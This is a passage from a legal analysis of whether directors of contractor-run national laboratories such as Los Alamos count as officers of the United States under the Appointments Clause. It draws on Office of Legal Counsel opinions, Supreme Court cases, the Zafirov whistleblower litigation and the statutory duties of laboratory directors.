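In November 2022, Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith as a special counsel, a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department's usual chain of command, to run two criminal investigations involving Donald Trump. No statute in force created an office of special counsel. The department relied on its own regulations and on general laws about hiring prosecutors and assigning work to them.

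In *Trump v. United States* (1 July 2024), the Supreme Court ruled on a former President's immunity from prosecution. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to question whether any law had established Special Counsel Jack Smith's office. He argued, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, that the President "cannot create offices at his pleasure". He linked this rule to the Declaration of Independence's complaint that the king had set up "a multitude of New Offices". No other justice joined the opinion.

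Two weeks later, in *United States v. Trump*, Judge Aileen Cannon of the federal court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed Smith's prosecution of Trump over classified documents, holding that no statute authorised Smith's appointment. The Justice Department appealed, but it dropped the case against Trump after he won the 2024 election and the case against his two co-defendants early in 2025, so the Eleventh Circuit never reviewed the ruling. Cannon's view is far from settled, because in 2019 the D.C. Circuit had upheld the appointment of an earlier special counsel, Robert Mueller, under the same general laws.

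Thomas and Cannon both used the creation rule. Smith plainly had governmental power, and they treated the lack of a specific statute as a reason he could not use it. By the same reasoning, someone challenging a laboratory director with significant authority could object that no law establishes the directorship, which is the second premise of the defence's own contract argument.

### The lawsuits over Elon Musk

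The government relied on the definition in 2025. President Trump had set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and staff, and Elon Musk appeared to lead it. A group of states sued in Washington, in *New Mexico v. Musk*, alleging that Musk was using the powers of an officer without Senate confirmation. The government's main reply was that Congress had given him no office with formal powers, so the Appointments Clause did not apply to him. It also said he was only an adviser.

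The federal trial court rejected the argument about the missing office in May 2025 and again in March 2026. It reasoned that, under the government's view, a President could take over Congress's power to create an important office and then fill it without the Senate. The court also held that the states had adequately alleged a continuing position, partly because the post of DOGE leader would exist for at least 18 months and would continue after its holder left. These rulings let the claim proceed but did not establish what Musk had done.

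A federal court in Maryland had reached a similar view in *Does 1-26 v. Musk* in March 2025. It found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed over at least one decision they attributed to Musk, and warned against "an end-run around the Appointments Clause". The Fourth Circuit put the court's order on hold during the appeal. The Congressional Research Service's guide of 1 May 2026 described the underlying question as still in litigation.

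The Musk cases are an imperfect comparison for the laboratories. The trial court in Washington feared that a President would bypass Congress, but Congress has approved management contracts since 1946 and funds the laboratories every year. For the laboratories, the danger is that Congress itself might use a contract to avoid the Appointments Clause, as in OLC's example. Still, the Musk rulings are recent and deal directly with the claim that someone without an office cannot violate the clause, which the trial courts have so far not accepted.

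West agrees with OLC that informal advisers are not officers, but adds that if an adviser tries to bind someone, the real objection is that no statute authorised the act. This view would exempt Musk or a laboratory director from the Appointments Clause, but it would not make their unauthorised decisions valid.

### Does a statute have to assign the duty?

Some historical work treats the missing statute as more important. In *Who Are “Officers of the United States”?* (2018), Jennifer Mascott studied how founding-era writers used the word "officer" and how the First Congress filled federal jobs. She concluded that the word covered any official with ongoing responsibility for a governmental duty, however minor. That included clerks who kept records required by statute, but apparently not messengers, whose tasks no statute mentioned. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch adopted her test in *Lucia*.

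Under this test, a director with no statutory duty would not be an officer. Mascott also found that the First Congress left many contractors, such as those who built lighthouses, outside the clause. But under her test, the defence could not also argue that directors lack significant authority. If a statute gave a director even one continuing duty, the importance of that duty would not matter. Mascott also suggests that some duties may be too significant to give to a contractor.

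The historian David Currie offered evidence that some public servants did not need an office created by law. One of Washington's first acts as President was to send Gouverneur Morris to explore a commercial treaty with Britain, though no statute authorized the mission. Mascott thinks the President's special role in foreign affairs may explain this. If so, the example is little evidence about whether the director of a domestic weapons laboratory needs such an office.

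West objects that Mascott's test draws an arbitrary line. Suppose a statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to appoint a driver and required the driver to provide bottled water and pleasant conversation. Under Mascott's test, that driver would be an officer, but a driver from a company under contract to the agency would not. West sees no constitutional reason for the difference. He would ask whether the person can alter legal rights or obligations on behalf of the United States. He also warns that if powers passed on by regulation counted and powers passed on by contract did not, officials could avoid the clause by using contractors. The critics make a similar complaint about the laboratories.

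### How far the phrase can carry the defence

No statute creates the directorship, which is useful evidence that a director has no federal power of his or her own. But if directors have no such power, they fall outside the Appointments Clause because they lack significant authority, and the defence hardly needs to rely on the phrase "established by law".

The phrase "established by law" would matter most if a director had significant authority, but a defence based on it would be weak in that case. Under OLC's reasoning, the clause would apply anyway. On Thomas's view, nobody could use the power until Congress created an office. A lawyer for DOE could still cite the literal words of *Lucia* and the decision in *Navarro*, and the Supreme Court has not ruled that argument out. Winning on it would help somewhat, because the court would then only have to decide whether a private person may hold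 the power, and DOE's supervision of the laboratory would count in the director's favour.

But the defence would be relying on one sentence, about a point that nobody in *Lucia* disputed, to justify decades of appointments. OLC's 2025 opinion offers a firmer basis for the same result: the director works for a private company, and the position is not part of the federal government.

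## Is the company that runs a laboratory part of the federal government?

The Appointments Clause covers officers "of the United States", so a person who works outside the federal government might have real power under federal law without being such an officer. The Office of Legal Counsel took this view on 16 January 2025, advising that an officer's position must be part of the federal government "for constitutional purposes".

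The best defence of contractor-hired directors is probably that an officer's position must be part of the government and theirs is not. This argument does not depend on whether a statute created the directorship, and if it succeeds, the director's power does not matter. A court would have to decide whether Triad, or the job of running Los Alamos, belongs to the government.

### What OLC decided in January 2025

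OLC relied partly on *Hartwell*, where the Supreme Court described an office as a public station "conferred by the appointment of government". It also relied on *Financial Oversight and Management Board v. Aurelius* (2020), which concerned a board that Congress had set up to manage Puerto Rico's finances. The President had appointed the board's members without Senate confirmation. The Court held that they were not officers of the United States because their powers and duties were primarily local.

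*Aurelius* is good authority that "of the United States" excludes some people whom federal law puts in charge of public business. It is less useful for judging a laboratory contractor, because the board's members used the power of Puerto Rico's government, whereas any public power that the president of Triad holds could only be federal.

OLC's other main argument is that the Appointments Clause does not stop Congress from giving private people continuing responsibilities. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court let Congress give boards of coal producers a part in setting coal prices because they worked under a federal commission. OLC reasoned that this ruling is incompatible with a stricter reading of the Clause. In OLC's view, the limits on private people's power come from other law, mainly the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires a federal agency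 to supervise them.

But *Sunshine* can be explained another way, because the coal boards only proposed prices and the commission decided them. Under OLC's 2007 opinion, the boards would have been outside the Appointments Clause anyway, since their proposals bound nobody until an official adopted them. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the clause applies to a private person whose own decisions take legal effect.

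OLC also narrowed the other half of its test, significant authority. It said that its 2007 phrase "delegated sovereign authority" had always meant important power, and that not everyone with a share of federal power needs a constitutional appointment. Deputy marshals, for example, can use force, but they are employees because they act for a superior who holds the legal authority. OLC rejected Mascott's broader test, which could make a large part of the federal workforce officers.

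The opinion came out four days before a change of administration. The new administration could have withdrawn it but appears not to have. The Office of Legal Counsel's list of new opinions, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes the opinion, and no title on the list indicates that it was withdrawn or revised.

### The 1996 opinion and the 2007 "error"

The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) required that an officer hold a position of employment, that the position be within the federal government, and that it carry significant authority. Under this test, independent contractors were not officers because their duties came from an agreement rather than a chain of command. Private people who received duties under a federal law were not officers either, however significant the duties were.

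OLC's example was binding arbitration. When a federal agency agrees to arbitrate a dispute, a private arbitrator can impose a decision on the government that courts can review only to a limited extent. OLC accepted that this is significant authority but concluded that arbitrators are not officers, because the parties hire them for one dispute and they set their own pay. If an agency employed its own arbitrators and gave them all the attributes of an office, it would have to appoint them under the Appointments Clause, even though they would do the same work.

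In its 1996 opinion, OLC also disavowed the reasoning of four opinions it had written between 1987 and 1990, in which it treated anyone with significant federal authority as an officer. One concerned whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act, and another concerned a private lawyer who represented a federal agency in court.

The 1996 opinion is usually read to mean that nobody outside federal employment can hold a federal office. OLC read it that way in 2007, when it called that conclusion an error, and again in 2019. In January 2025, OLC said there was "less disagreement than first appears", noting that the 1996 opinion had not relied on labels. To decide whether a body was federal, OLC in 1996 had used a Supreme Court test based on who created the body and who controls it, an approach it praised in 2007.

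That is a fair account of part of the 1996 text, which was more qualified than its reputation suggests. According to one footnote, a private person with federal duties is not an officer "so long as" the statute does not give the role the tenure, pay and duties of a public office.

The two approaches can still give different answers. Suppose a statute let the head of a private company issue binding orders to the public for ten years. Under the 2007 opinion, that person would be an officer, because the position would be continuing and carry sovereign power. Under the 2025 opinion, the clause applies "when, and only when" the person or body is part of the government, so the head of a private company could hold the same power subject only to other constitutional limits.

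This is a large improvement for laboratory directors. DOE lawyers would presumably follow the newer opinion. But OLC did not withdraw the older one, and a judge who owes deference to neither could find the 2007 reasoning more convincing. The newer opinion also does not make clear whether to examine the company or the job, which matters a lot for someone who works for a private company and runs a government laboratory.

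### Who created the body, and who controls it?

The test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). The corporation, known as Amtrak, runs most long-distance passenger trains in the United States. It refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron at Pennsylvania Station in New York. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government, and Amtrak replied that it was a private company. Congress had provided by statute that Amtrak would not be a government agency.

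The Supreme Court held that the statute settled Amtrak's status only for matters within Congress's control. It held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue governmental objectives and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Otherwise, the Court said, a government could escape its most solemn obligations "by simply resorting to the corporate form".

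The Court contrasted Amtrak with Conrail, a freight railroad that Congress had also set up. Conrail was not part of the government, even though federal appointees held most of the votes on its board. Federal control would end once Conrail's debt to the government fell below half of its total debt, and the federal directors had the same job as the others, to earn a profit for shareholders.

*Lebron* was a free speech case, and the Court limited its holding to that subject. In 1996 OLC applied the test to the Appointments Clause too, because it found no principled reason to treat a body as governmental under one part of the Constitution and private under another.

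The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had given Amtrak and a federal agency joint power to set performance standards for passenger trains. The freight railroads, whose tracks Amtrak uses, objected that a private company could not have that power. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too. It looked beyond Amtrak's charter and board to "the practical reality of federal control and supervision". The government owned most of Amtrak's stock, Congress set many of its goals and required regular reports, and Amtrak depended on federal subsidies.

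*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) links the test to officer status most directly. Congress created the board to regulate the firms that audit public companies, and the SEC appoints its members. Congress specified in the statute that they were not government officials. The Court nevertheless treated the board as part of the government and its members as officers, but both sides had agreed on those points, so the Court did not have to decide them.

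All three cases concerned corporations that Congress had set up. For that reason, OLC warned in a footnote to the 2025 opinion that *Lebron*'s exact wording "may not be appropriate in all circumstances." It did not offer other wording for a body such as Triad, which was privately created but does almost only government work.

### Is Triad part of the government?

Two of the facts that mattered in these cases favour the defence. Congress did not create Triad. Its three members formed it as a limited liability company under state law, and they choose its board. The argument is even stronger for Stanford University, which existed long before it ran an accelerator laboratory for DOE.

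*Lebron* requires a government creator as well as a governmental purpose. Triad arguably has the purpose, because its members formed it to run Los Alamos and it would have little reason to exist without the contract, but the government did not create it. The Government Corporation Control Act generally requires an agency to have specific legal authority before it sets up a corporation to do its work. In September 2025, OLC considered whether the creation of Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a federally funded semiconductor research centre, violated that Act. DOE avoids the question by inviting bids from companies that other people have formed.

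The better argument for treating Triad as governmental is that the government controls it in practice. The government owns the site, sets the research objectives, pays the costs, grades the results and provides nearly all of Triad's income. If "practical reality" were the whole test, Triad might well count as governmental.

However, DOE has much of this control because it is the customer. The Navy has similar influence over a shipyard that builds only submarines, and few people would call the shipyard's chief executive a federal official. In the Amtrak cases, the government controlled the company through its board as well as from outside. DOE has a contract with Triad but no seats on its board, and Conrail suggests that even a majority of seats may not make a company part of the government. If the contract lets DOE have the laboratory's director removed, that would be a stronger sign of control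 than money or inspections.

Federal ownership of a laboratory's site is not strong evidence that the company running the laboratory is part of the federal government. In *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), which OLC cited with approval, road users challenged tolls that helped pay for a rail line to Dulles airport. The airports authority leases Dulles from the federal government, but the Fourth Circuit held that the authority was not a federal body, because Virginia and the District of Columbia had created it and the federal government appointed only a few members of its board. The Appointments Clause therefore had little relevance to the case.

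*Kerpen* is useful to the defence, but it is not a perfect match because the airports authority is a public body that answers to a state and a city. Its leaders therefore had a public source of authority other than federal law. OLC nevertheless treated the decision as one about private entities.

The director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory works for a state institution, the University of California, which runs the laboratory. OLC has long held that Congress can give state officials a role under federal law without making them federal officers, because their offices come from the state. In 2025 it limited this position, adding that a state official whose power is primarily federal may in effect hold a federal position. The clause clearly does not cover a governor who receives one federal duty. But a laboratory director does little except run a federal laboratory, so if the director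 has any public power at all, most of it is probably federal.

Triad, as a company, is probably not part of the federal government. It fails the test's creation requirement, and the government has no formal control over its board. A court could find otherwise only by giving practical control more weight than the Supreme Court has so far.

### The New Mexico tax case

The Supreme Court examined the status of contractors at nuclear laboratories in a tax case, *United States v. New Mexico* (1982). The case involved three companies that worked for the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor agencies. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of Western Electric, ran the Sandia laboratories without a fee. The other two companies worked at Los Alamos for fixed fees. The Zia Company provided maintenance and other services, and its subsidiary, Los Alamos Constructors, did construction and repair work.

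The government paid the companies' costs in advance by letting them draw on special bank accounts that held federal money, and it owned whatever they bought as soon as the seller delivered it. New Mexico taxed the money that passed through the companies as business receipts, and it also taxed their use of government property. The United States sued because a state may not tax the federal government, and the government was paying these taxes through the companies.

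All nine justices sided with New Mexico. They held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two are so closely connected that they "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity that the state is taxing. The Court found these companies separate because they were privately owned, federal officials did not run their daily operations, and they bought goods in their own names. In 1977 the government had amended the contracts to call the companies its agents for some purposes, but the Court did not think that was enough. It held that even Sandia had to pay the tax, although Sandia earned no fee and owned almost nothing.

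That is valuable evidence for the defence, because the Court knew that the government owned the sites, paid the costs and directed the work, and still regarded the contractors as private businesses. If those facts did not make Zia part of the government in 1982, it is hard to see why they would make Triad part of it now.

But a ruling on tax cannot settle who is an officer. The Court kept the immunity narrow to protect the states' power to raise money, while the Appointments Clause is meant to make someone accountable for choosing powerful officials. Congress also cannot exempt an officer from the Appointments Clause, though it can exempt contractors from state taxes if it dislikes the result of a tax ruling.

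The Court also limited its answer to the activity being taxed. Any business buys equipment and uses buildings. A company could be separate from the government when it buys a lathe and still supply the person who makes a decision on the government's behalf. A challenger would look for federal power in that decision, and the tax ruling doesn't help determine whether it is there.

### Can the job be federal if the employer is private?

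OLC's 2025 wording leaves room for this argument. Its test refers to a *position* that is part of the federal government, although most of its examples concern whole organisations. A private company might employ someone who also holds a government post.

The clearest example is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the government's monetary policy. Seven of its 12 members are the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five are presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks, which are private corporations owned by commercial banks. In *Melcher v. FOMC* (1986), a federal trial court held that those five were private individuals, not officers of the United States.

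The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019) rejected that conclusion. Citing its 2007 opinion, OLC said that the clause can apply to someone who works outside the government. It added that even if the clause covers only positions within the government, the bank presidents are federal officials when they sit on the committee, because a statute created the committee to make policy for the government, and the Board of Governors appoints them and can remove them.

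OLC did not decide whether a bank president is an officer while doing the bank's other work, or whether the banks themselves are governmental. So the same person could be an officer in one role and a private executive in another. The point remains contested. *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution*, a 2024 law review article, describes the committee as including "nongovernmental officials".

The committee is a useful model for a challenge to a laboratory director. The challenger could concede that Triad is private but argue that the directorship is a federal post that Triad fills. As evidence, the challenger could point out that Los Alamos has kept its name, site and mission while its contractors have changed.

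The defence can point out that a statute created the Open Market Committee and gave its members votes on government policy, while a laboratory is a government facility whose staff and suppliers deal with the contractor. Unless a statute gives a laboratory director powers as director, it is unclear what federal post the director would hold apart from the job at Triad.

A test that looked only at the company, and not at the position, would have an odd result. OLC's 2007 example was a contract to supervise the Justice Department. If an ordinary private company won that contract, it would fail *Lebron*'s test, because the government neither created it nor chose its board. The person in charge of federal prosecutions would then fall outside the Appointments Clause. OLC did not discuss this example in 2025, but it described its overall approach as consistent. The sensible way to reconcile the two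 opinions is to treat running the Justice Department as a federal position, whoever pays the salary.

Running a laboratory is further from the core of government than running the Justice Department, because it involves research, construction and personnel management, all of which private institutions also do. The more a director makes decisions that only a government can make, the easier it is to call the position federal. In practice, then, the questions of status and power may be less separate than OLC's two-part test suggests.

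The Federal Reserve opinion also shows how private parties can lawfully choose an officer. Directors of a regional bank select its president, and a statute requires the Board of Governors to approve the choice. Following *Hartwell*, OLC counted that approval as an appointment by the head of a department. It stressed that the Board can dismiss the directors who select the president and can keep rejecting candidates until it finds one acceptable. It warned that a list of candidates from a body outside the department's control would raise different questions. DOE does not choose or dismiss Triad's board, so its approval of a laboratory director would be harder to defend as an appointment, even if a statute required that approval.

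### The dispute over whistleblowers

In False Claims Act cases, courts have had a chance to decide whether a private person can be an officer of the United States. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. She sued in the government's name, as the Act allows. The government chose not to take over the case, so she ran it herself for five years.

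A federal judge in Florida dismissed the case in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Fla. Med. Assocs., LLC* (Mizelle 2024), holding that Zafirov had the powers of an officer without a valid appointment. "Zafirov appointed herself", Mizelle wrote. Zafirov had decided whom to sue, what to claim and what evidence to seek, all on behalf of the United States and without having to consult anyone in the executive branch. She could also appeal without the Solicitor General's approval, which even a Senate-confirmed US Attorney needs.

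Mizelle also noted that whistleblowers take no oath and receive no commission. The government's lawyers could use the same facts to argue that a whistleblower is outside the government. Mizelle started from the power whistleblowers exercise and treated the missing oath and commission as part of the problem, much as OLC had reasoned in 2007. In its 2025 opinion, issued less than four months later, OLC started from whether the person is in the government, and it said specifically that whistleblowers who sue under the Act hold no position there.

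The Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle's ruling on 1 September 2026 because a whistleblower's role is not a continuing position. Zafirov and the United States had also argued that whistleblowers are private parties who pursue a private interest and have no executive power. The court did not decide that point. In a footnote to its opinion, which is reproduced in full in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the court assumed without deciding that the *Lucia* test applies to people who are not government employees.

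The outcome therefore does little to help a laboratory director. The Eleventh Circuit decided the case on continuity, the one element that a directorship probably meets, and did not settle the element on which the defence most needs support. Its method may be more useful to a challenger. The court judged continuity by the person's actual role, and a court that judged status the same way might give more weight to a director's real duties than to Triad's corporate papers.

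Other challenges to the Act continue. The Eleventh Circuit sent Zafirov's case back to the trial court to consider whether the Act takes executive power away from the President, and similar cases are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Those arguments do not require anyone to be an officer, so a ruling that accepted them could threaten a private person's use of federal power even if OLC's 2025 test is right.

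The government's defence of the Act relies heavily on history, because Congress has let private people sue on the government's behalf since the founding era. Akerman reports that the government acknowledged in its reply brief that the practice would raise substantial constitutional questions if it "were a recent development". Contractors have run the national laboratories, with Congress's approval, only since the 1940s. That is long enough to make a court cautious, but it is not evidence of what the founders thought a private company could do.

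## What powers do laboratory directors hold under statute and contract?

Congress has given the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories duties that no ordinary supplier has, but nearly all are reporting duties. Directors come closer to using federal power in two less prominent tasks, signing research agreements on an agency's behalf and clearing some nuclear facilities to restart.

Congress has mostly left the decisions to federal officials. The U.S. Code makes NNSA's Administrator, who needs Senate confirmation, responsible for the contracts for running the weapons laboratories. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy, not the laboratory's director, to ensure that Los Alamos can make at least 30 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) a year.

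### The annual stockpile assessment

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national security laboratories, design and maintain US nuclear weapons. Each laboratory's director must assess every year the weapon types for which he or she is directly responsible (*Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, 10 U.S.C. § 6117). This duty was in 50 U.S.C. § 2525 until December 2025, when Congress moved the Atomic Energy Defense Act to title 10. Contracts and orders made under the old numbering stayed in force.

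Each director must set up a "red team", including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. By 1 December the director reports to the Secretary of Energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments. In the report, the director must decide whether any problems can be resolved only by testing a weapon underground. If so, the director must identify the necessary tests and explain why nothing else would work. The director must also identify tests that would be useful but not essential, and judge how ready the country is to carry them out.

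By 1 February, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must send each report to the President "without change", along with their own conclusions about the stockpile and any comments. The President has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If the President misses that date, the directors must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March.

The duty is strong evidence that the directorship is a continuing position, because it recurs every year and belongs to whoever heads the laboratory. DOE and Triad cannot remove it by contract, because a statute imposes it. Congress also put the directors on the same short list of "officials" as the head of US Strategic Command, the military commander responsible for nuclear forces.

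The law also weakens the claim that no statute establishes the directorship. In section 6117, Congress plainly assumed that each laboratory would have a head who could carry out the duty, although it did not create the post or set a salary or method of appointment. Marshall accepted a similarly indirect basis for the office in *Maurice*. A challenger could argue that the weapons laboratory directors have at least as strong a statutory basis.

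But the assessment is weak evidence of binding authority. If a director reports that a test is necessary or a warhead is unreliable, the test still requires the President's order, and the military does not have to withdraw the warhead. The recommendations of the experts in *Braidwood*, by contrast, obliged insurers to pay for treatment. A laboratory director's report looks more like the information-gathering that the Court in *Buckley* did not count as significant authority.

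A challenger's best reply is that nobody may edit the report. OLC concluded in 2007 that most contractors are not officers because their work has no legal effect until an official adopts it, and here no official can adopt or reject the director's words before they reach the President. That makes the director unusually independent, but it does not by itself give the director legal power. The Secretaries can disagree with the director in the documents they send with the report, and the President can ignore all of them. Congress presumably wanted the President to receive the laboratory's technical advice unaltered.

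The military commander's place on the list does not change this. The commander is an officer because of a military appointment and command, and would still be one without the annual report, whereas the director has only the reporting duty.

In practice, a director's doubts about a warhead could have enormous consequences, because few people outside the laboratories could contradict them. Under OLC's reasoning, such influence does not make a director an officer.

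### Reporting problems and taking direction

The directors have a second reporting duty. If a laboratory discovers a problem that significantly affects confidence in a nuclear weapon, its head must tell NNSA's Administrator as soon as practicable. The Administrator then has 10 days to send the report, with comments, to the defence committees, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and the President. This duty is now in section 6124 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reports on Critical Difficulties at National Security Laboratories and Nuclear Weapons*. It was previously in section 2533 of title 50, whose notes trace it to a 1996 law.

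A director's report does have a legal consequence here, because the Administrator must forward it, but need not agree with it. Triggering an official duty is still far short of sovereign power. Private people routinely trigger such duties, for example when they apply for a permit and an agency has to answer. Congress also gave the reporting duty to the heads of the weapons production plants, so it does not single out laboratory directors as having special authority.

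A separate provision, 50 U.S.C. § 2410, exempts NNSA's contractors and their employees from direction by DOE officials outside NNSA, other than the Secretary. Congress passed it in 1999 as part of the law that created NNSA. The act Congress moved in 2025 was a different one, so the provision appears to have kept its old number.

This provision does not give the director power over anyone. It mostly protects the laboratories from interference by the rest of DOE, and it preserves the freedom of laboratory heads, and of any other contractor employee, to communicate technical findings to DOE, the President or Congress. It could still be cited as evidence that directors are part of the government, since Congress does not normally need to say which officials may command a supplier's employees. It suggests that the Secretary and NNSA direct the people at Los Alamos much as they direct their own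 staff.

Mascott's broader test would give these duties more weight, since the heads of the three weapons laboratories have at least two continuing duties by statute. Under that test, they would probably be officers unless the early exception for contractors applied. But neither OLC nor a majority of the Supreme Court has adopted the test, so for now it is only a risk to the defence.

### Signing agreements for the government

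The best evidence that a director can bind the government is a technology transfer law that also covers civilian laboratories. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, an agency may permit the director of a contractor-run laboratory to enter into cooperative research and development agreements "on behalf of such agency". Under these agreements, a federal laboratory works with a company, university or other partner and contributes resources such as staff, equipment and patents, but not money.

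Under these agreements, the laboratory can promise a partner a licence to future inventions, or waive in advance the government's claim to own what the partner's employees invent, as long as the government keeps a licence to use it. Congress also requires directors to give special consideration to small businesses when choosing partners, and to prefer US firms that agree to manufacture substantially in the United States. A director who applies those rules is distributing a valuable public benefit under statutory criteria, which looks more like government work than repairing a building does.

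Congress gave directors of contractor-run laboratories less freedom than directors of federally run ones. At a laboratory that federal employees run, the agency may let the director sign agreements and can reserve 30 days to object. At a contractor-run laboratory, the agency normally has to approve the proposed agreement, and a statement describing the joint work, before the laboratory can sign. The agency has 30 days to approve the documents, reject them or ask for changes. A director who signs after approval is only carrying out a federal official's decision.

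However, the agency may waive this approval "under such circumstances as the agency considers appropriate". A director who signed under a waiver would commit the government to terms that no federal official had agreed to. In 2007, OLC gave authority over government contracts as an example of sovereign power. If a director regularly signed agreements under waivers, the position would arguably meet both parts of OLC's 2007 test.

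The defence has two answers. The first is that the agency decides whether to grant a waiver and can presumably stop granting them, so the director has only as much freedom as the agency allows. This helps only a little, because the junior revenue officers of the 1790s were officers even though their superiors could reverse them. The second, better answer is that universities and companies make research agreements and license patents every day, so this may be the kind of "proprietary" work that any owner does. The Congressional Research Service treats the power to sign government contracts as an open question, and a court might well find a routine research partnership not important enough to count.

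Congress was more careful about who may exempt research results from these agreements from disclosure under the freedom of information laws, which is allowed for up to five years. At a federally run laboratory the director may grant the exemption, but at a contractor-run laboratory only the agency may. A 2021 amendment lets an agency authorise "the director" to protect some information for up to 30 years, but it is unclear whether that includes a contractor's director.

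### Choosing and removing a director

DOE's standard clause for M&O contracts, *Contractor's organization* (2000) (48 C.F.R. § 970.5203-3), requires the contractor to keep a full-time representative in charge of the site who is "satisfactory to the Contracting Officer", the federal official who manages the contract. The contractor must also give that official a chart of its key personnel. Under DOE's usual clause on key personnel, the contractor needs the contracting officer's written approval before it replaces anyone listed as key personnel.

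DOE can reject a contractor's choice of director, but it does not appoint the director. A contracting officer, who is not the head of a department, gives the approval under a contract, not under a statute that gives anyone the power to appoint. In *Hartwell*, the Secretary of the Treasury himself approved the clerk's appointment, as a statute required. If a laboratory directorship were an office, a contracting officer's approval would not make the appointment valid.

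DOE has more control over removal. Under the same clause, the contracting officer can, with the Secretary of Energy's approval, make the contractor take an employee off the work if DOE considers the person incompetent, careless, insubordinate or harmful to the department's mission by their presence. The clause specifically lets DOE have the contractor's "most senior key person" removed for serious failures in performing the contract. At Los Alamos, that person is presumably Thom Mason.

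DOE's power to have a director removed from the laboratory's work strengthens the argument that the government controls the directorship, because customers usually cannot order a supplier to replace its chief executive. This control is still weaker than the government's control in the Amtrak cases, because a removed director can stay on the company's payroll and the company proposes the successor. If a court decided that a director was an officer, the Secretary's part in removal would make it easier to classify the director as an inferior officer, as in *Braidwood*.

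In January 2003 John Browne resigned as director of Los Alamos after allegations of theft and misuse of purchasing cards at the laboratory, and after sharp criticism from the Secretary of Energy. DOE's displeasure clearly mattered, but the University of California, which then ran the laboratory, appointed the interim director, a retired vice admiral named George Nanos. Fifteen years later the directorship changed because a new contractor, Triad, took over the laboratory with Mason as director.

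### Spending federal money

The director of Los Alamos oversees a budget of more than $5 billion, nearly all of it federal. Paying out government money is on OLC's 2007 list of sovereign powers, and it was part of the Army office James Maurice held in the 1820s. A challenger could fairly ask why the director, who is responsible for far larger purchases, holds a lesser position than Maurice did.

Maurice spent the money as the government's agent, under Army regulations, while a laboratory contractor generally makes purchases in its own name. The Supreme Court relied on that difference in the New Mexico tax case. The contractor promises to pay its suppliers, and the government separately promises to cover the contractor's costs. Although the money comes from the same place either way, OLC accepted a similar distinction in 2007 when it discussed the grant for the fellowship programme.

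The same reasoning covers most of a director's daily work. A director hires scientists, disciplines staff, chooses equipment and decides which experiment gets space in a building. These decisions matter to the people involved, but the director makes them as the head of a company, and a university president has similar powers over a campus.

### Who approves dangerous work?

Nuclear safety is a more likely area for public power, because a mistake could hurt people who have no contract with anyone. DOE regulates its own nuclear sites under 10 C.F.R. Part 830. For each of the more hazardous facilities, the contractor prepares a "safety basis", which analyses what could go wrong and sets limits and controls to keep the work safe. DOE must approve it, and the contractor must then work within it. The contractor can make changes on its own if they raise no new safety question, but it must use a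 DOE-approved procedure to decide which changes qualify.

The director therefore has broad discretion in running the laboratory, within limits that a federal official has accepted. This supports the defence because DOE decides how much risk to allow and the contractor manages the work.

Federal control over starting or restarting a facility is less clear. *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order DOE issued in August, covers the two most hazardous classes of nuclear facility, in which an accident could have serious effects across the site or beyond it. DOE keeps several decisions for its own officials. Only the Secretary or a designee may approve the first start-up of a reactor. DOE also approves the start-up of new facilities and any restart after one of its managers has ordered a shutdown for safety reasons.

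A "Senior Contractor Official" now approves many other decisions. These include a restart after a shutdown of more than 24 months or after a major modification, a new activity that follows a major modification inside an existing facility, and "all other cases" that DOE did not list.

This is a considerable change from the previous order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024). Under that order, federal officials approved restarts of facilities in the top two hazard classes after extended shutdowns (more than 12 months) or substantial modifications. They could delegate some decisions to a senior contractor official, but mainly for the least hazardous class or for cases outside the listed categories. DOE had already moved towards the new approach at sites under its Office of Nuclear Energy in another order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart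 Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025).

The contractor's approval is a decision rather than advice, because it takes effect at once. Before giving it, the contractor must complete a review showing reasonable assurance of adequate protection for workers, the public and the environment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar judgement when it licenses a commercial reactor. A challenger would quote the Department of Energy's description of line management as an "unbroken chain of responsibility" that runs from the Secretary down to contractors and subcontractors.

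Restart approval is probably not an exercise of sovereign power. The contractor is approving its own work, not licensing someone else's, and any company that runs a dangerous plant has to decide when the plant is ready. DOE must first agree to the contractor's plan for the review, and it has already approved the safety basis. It can also order a shutdown, after which only DOE can allow the restart. People who live nearby face a risk, but the contractor's decision does not change their legal rights.

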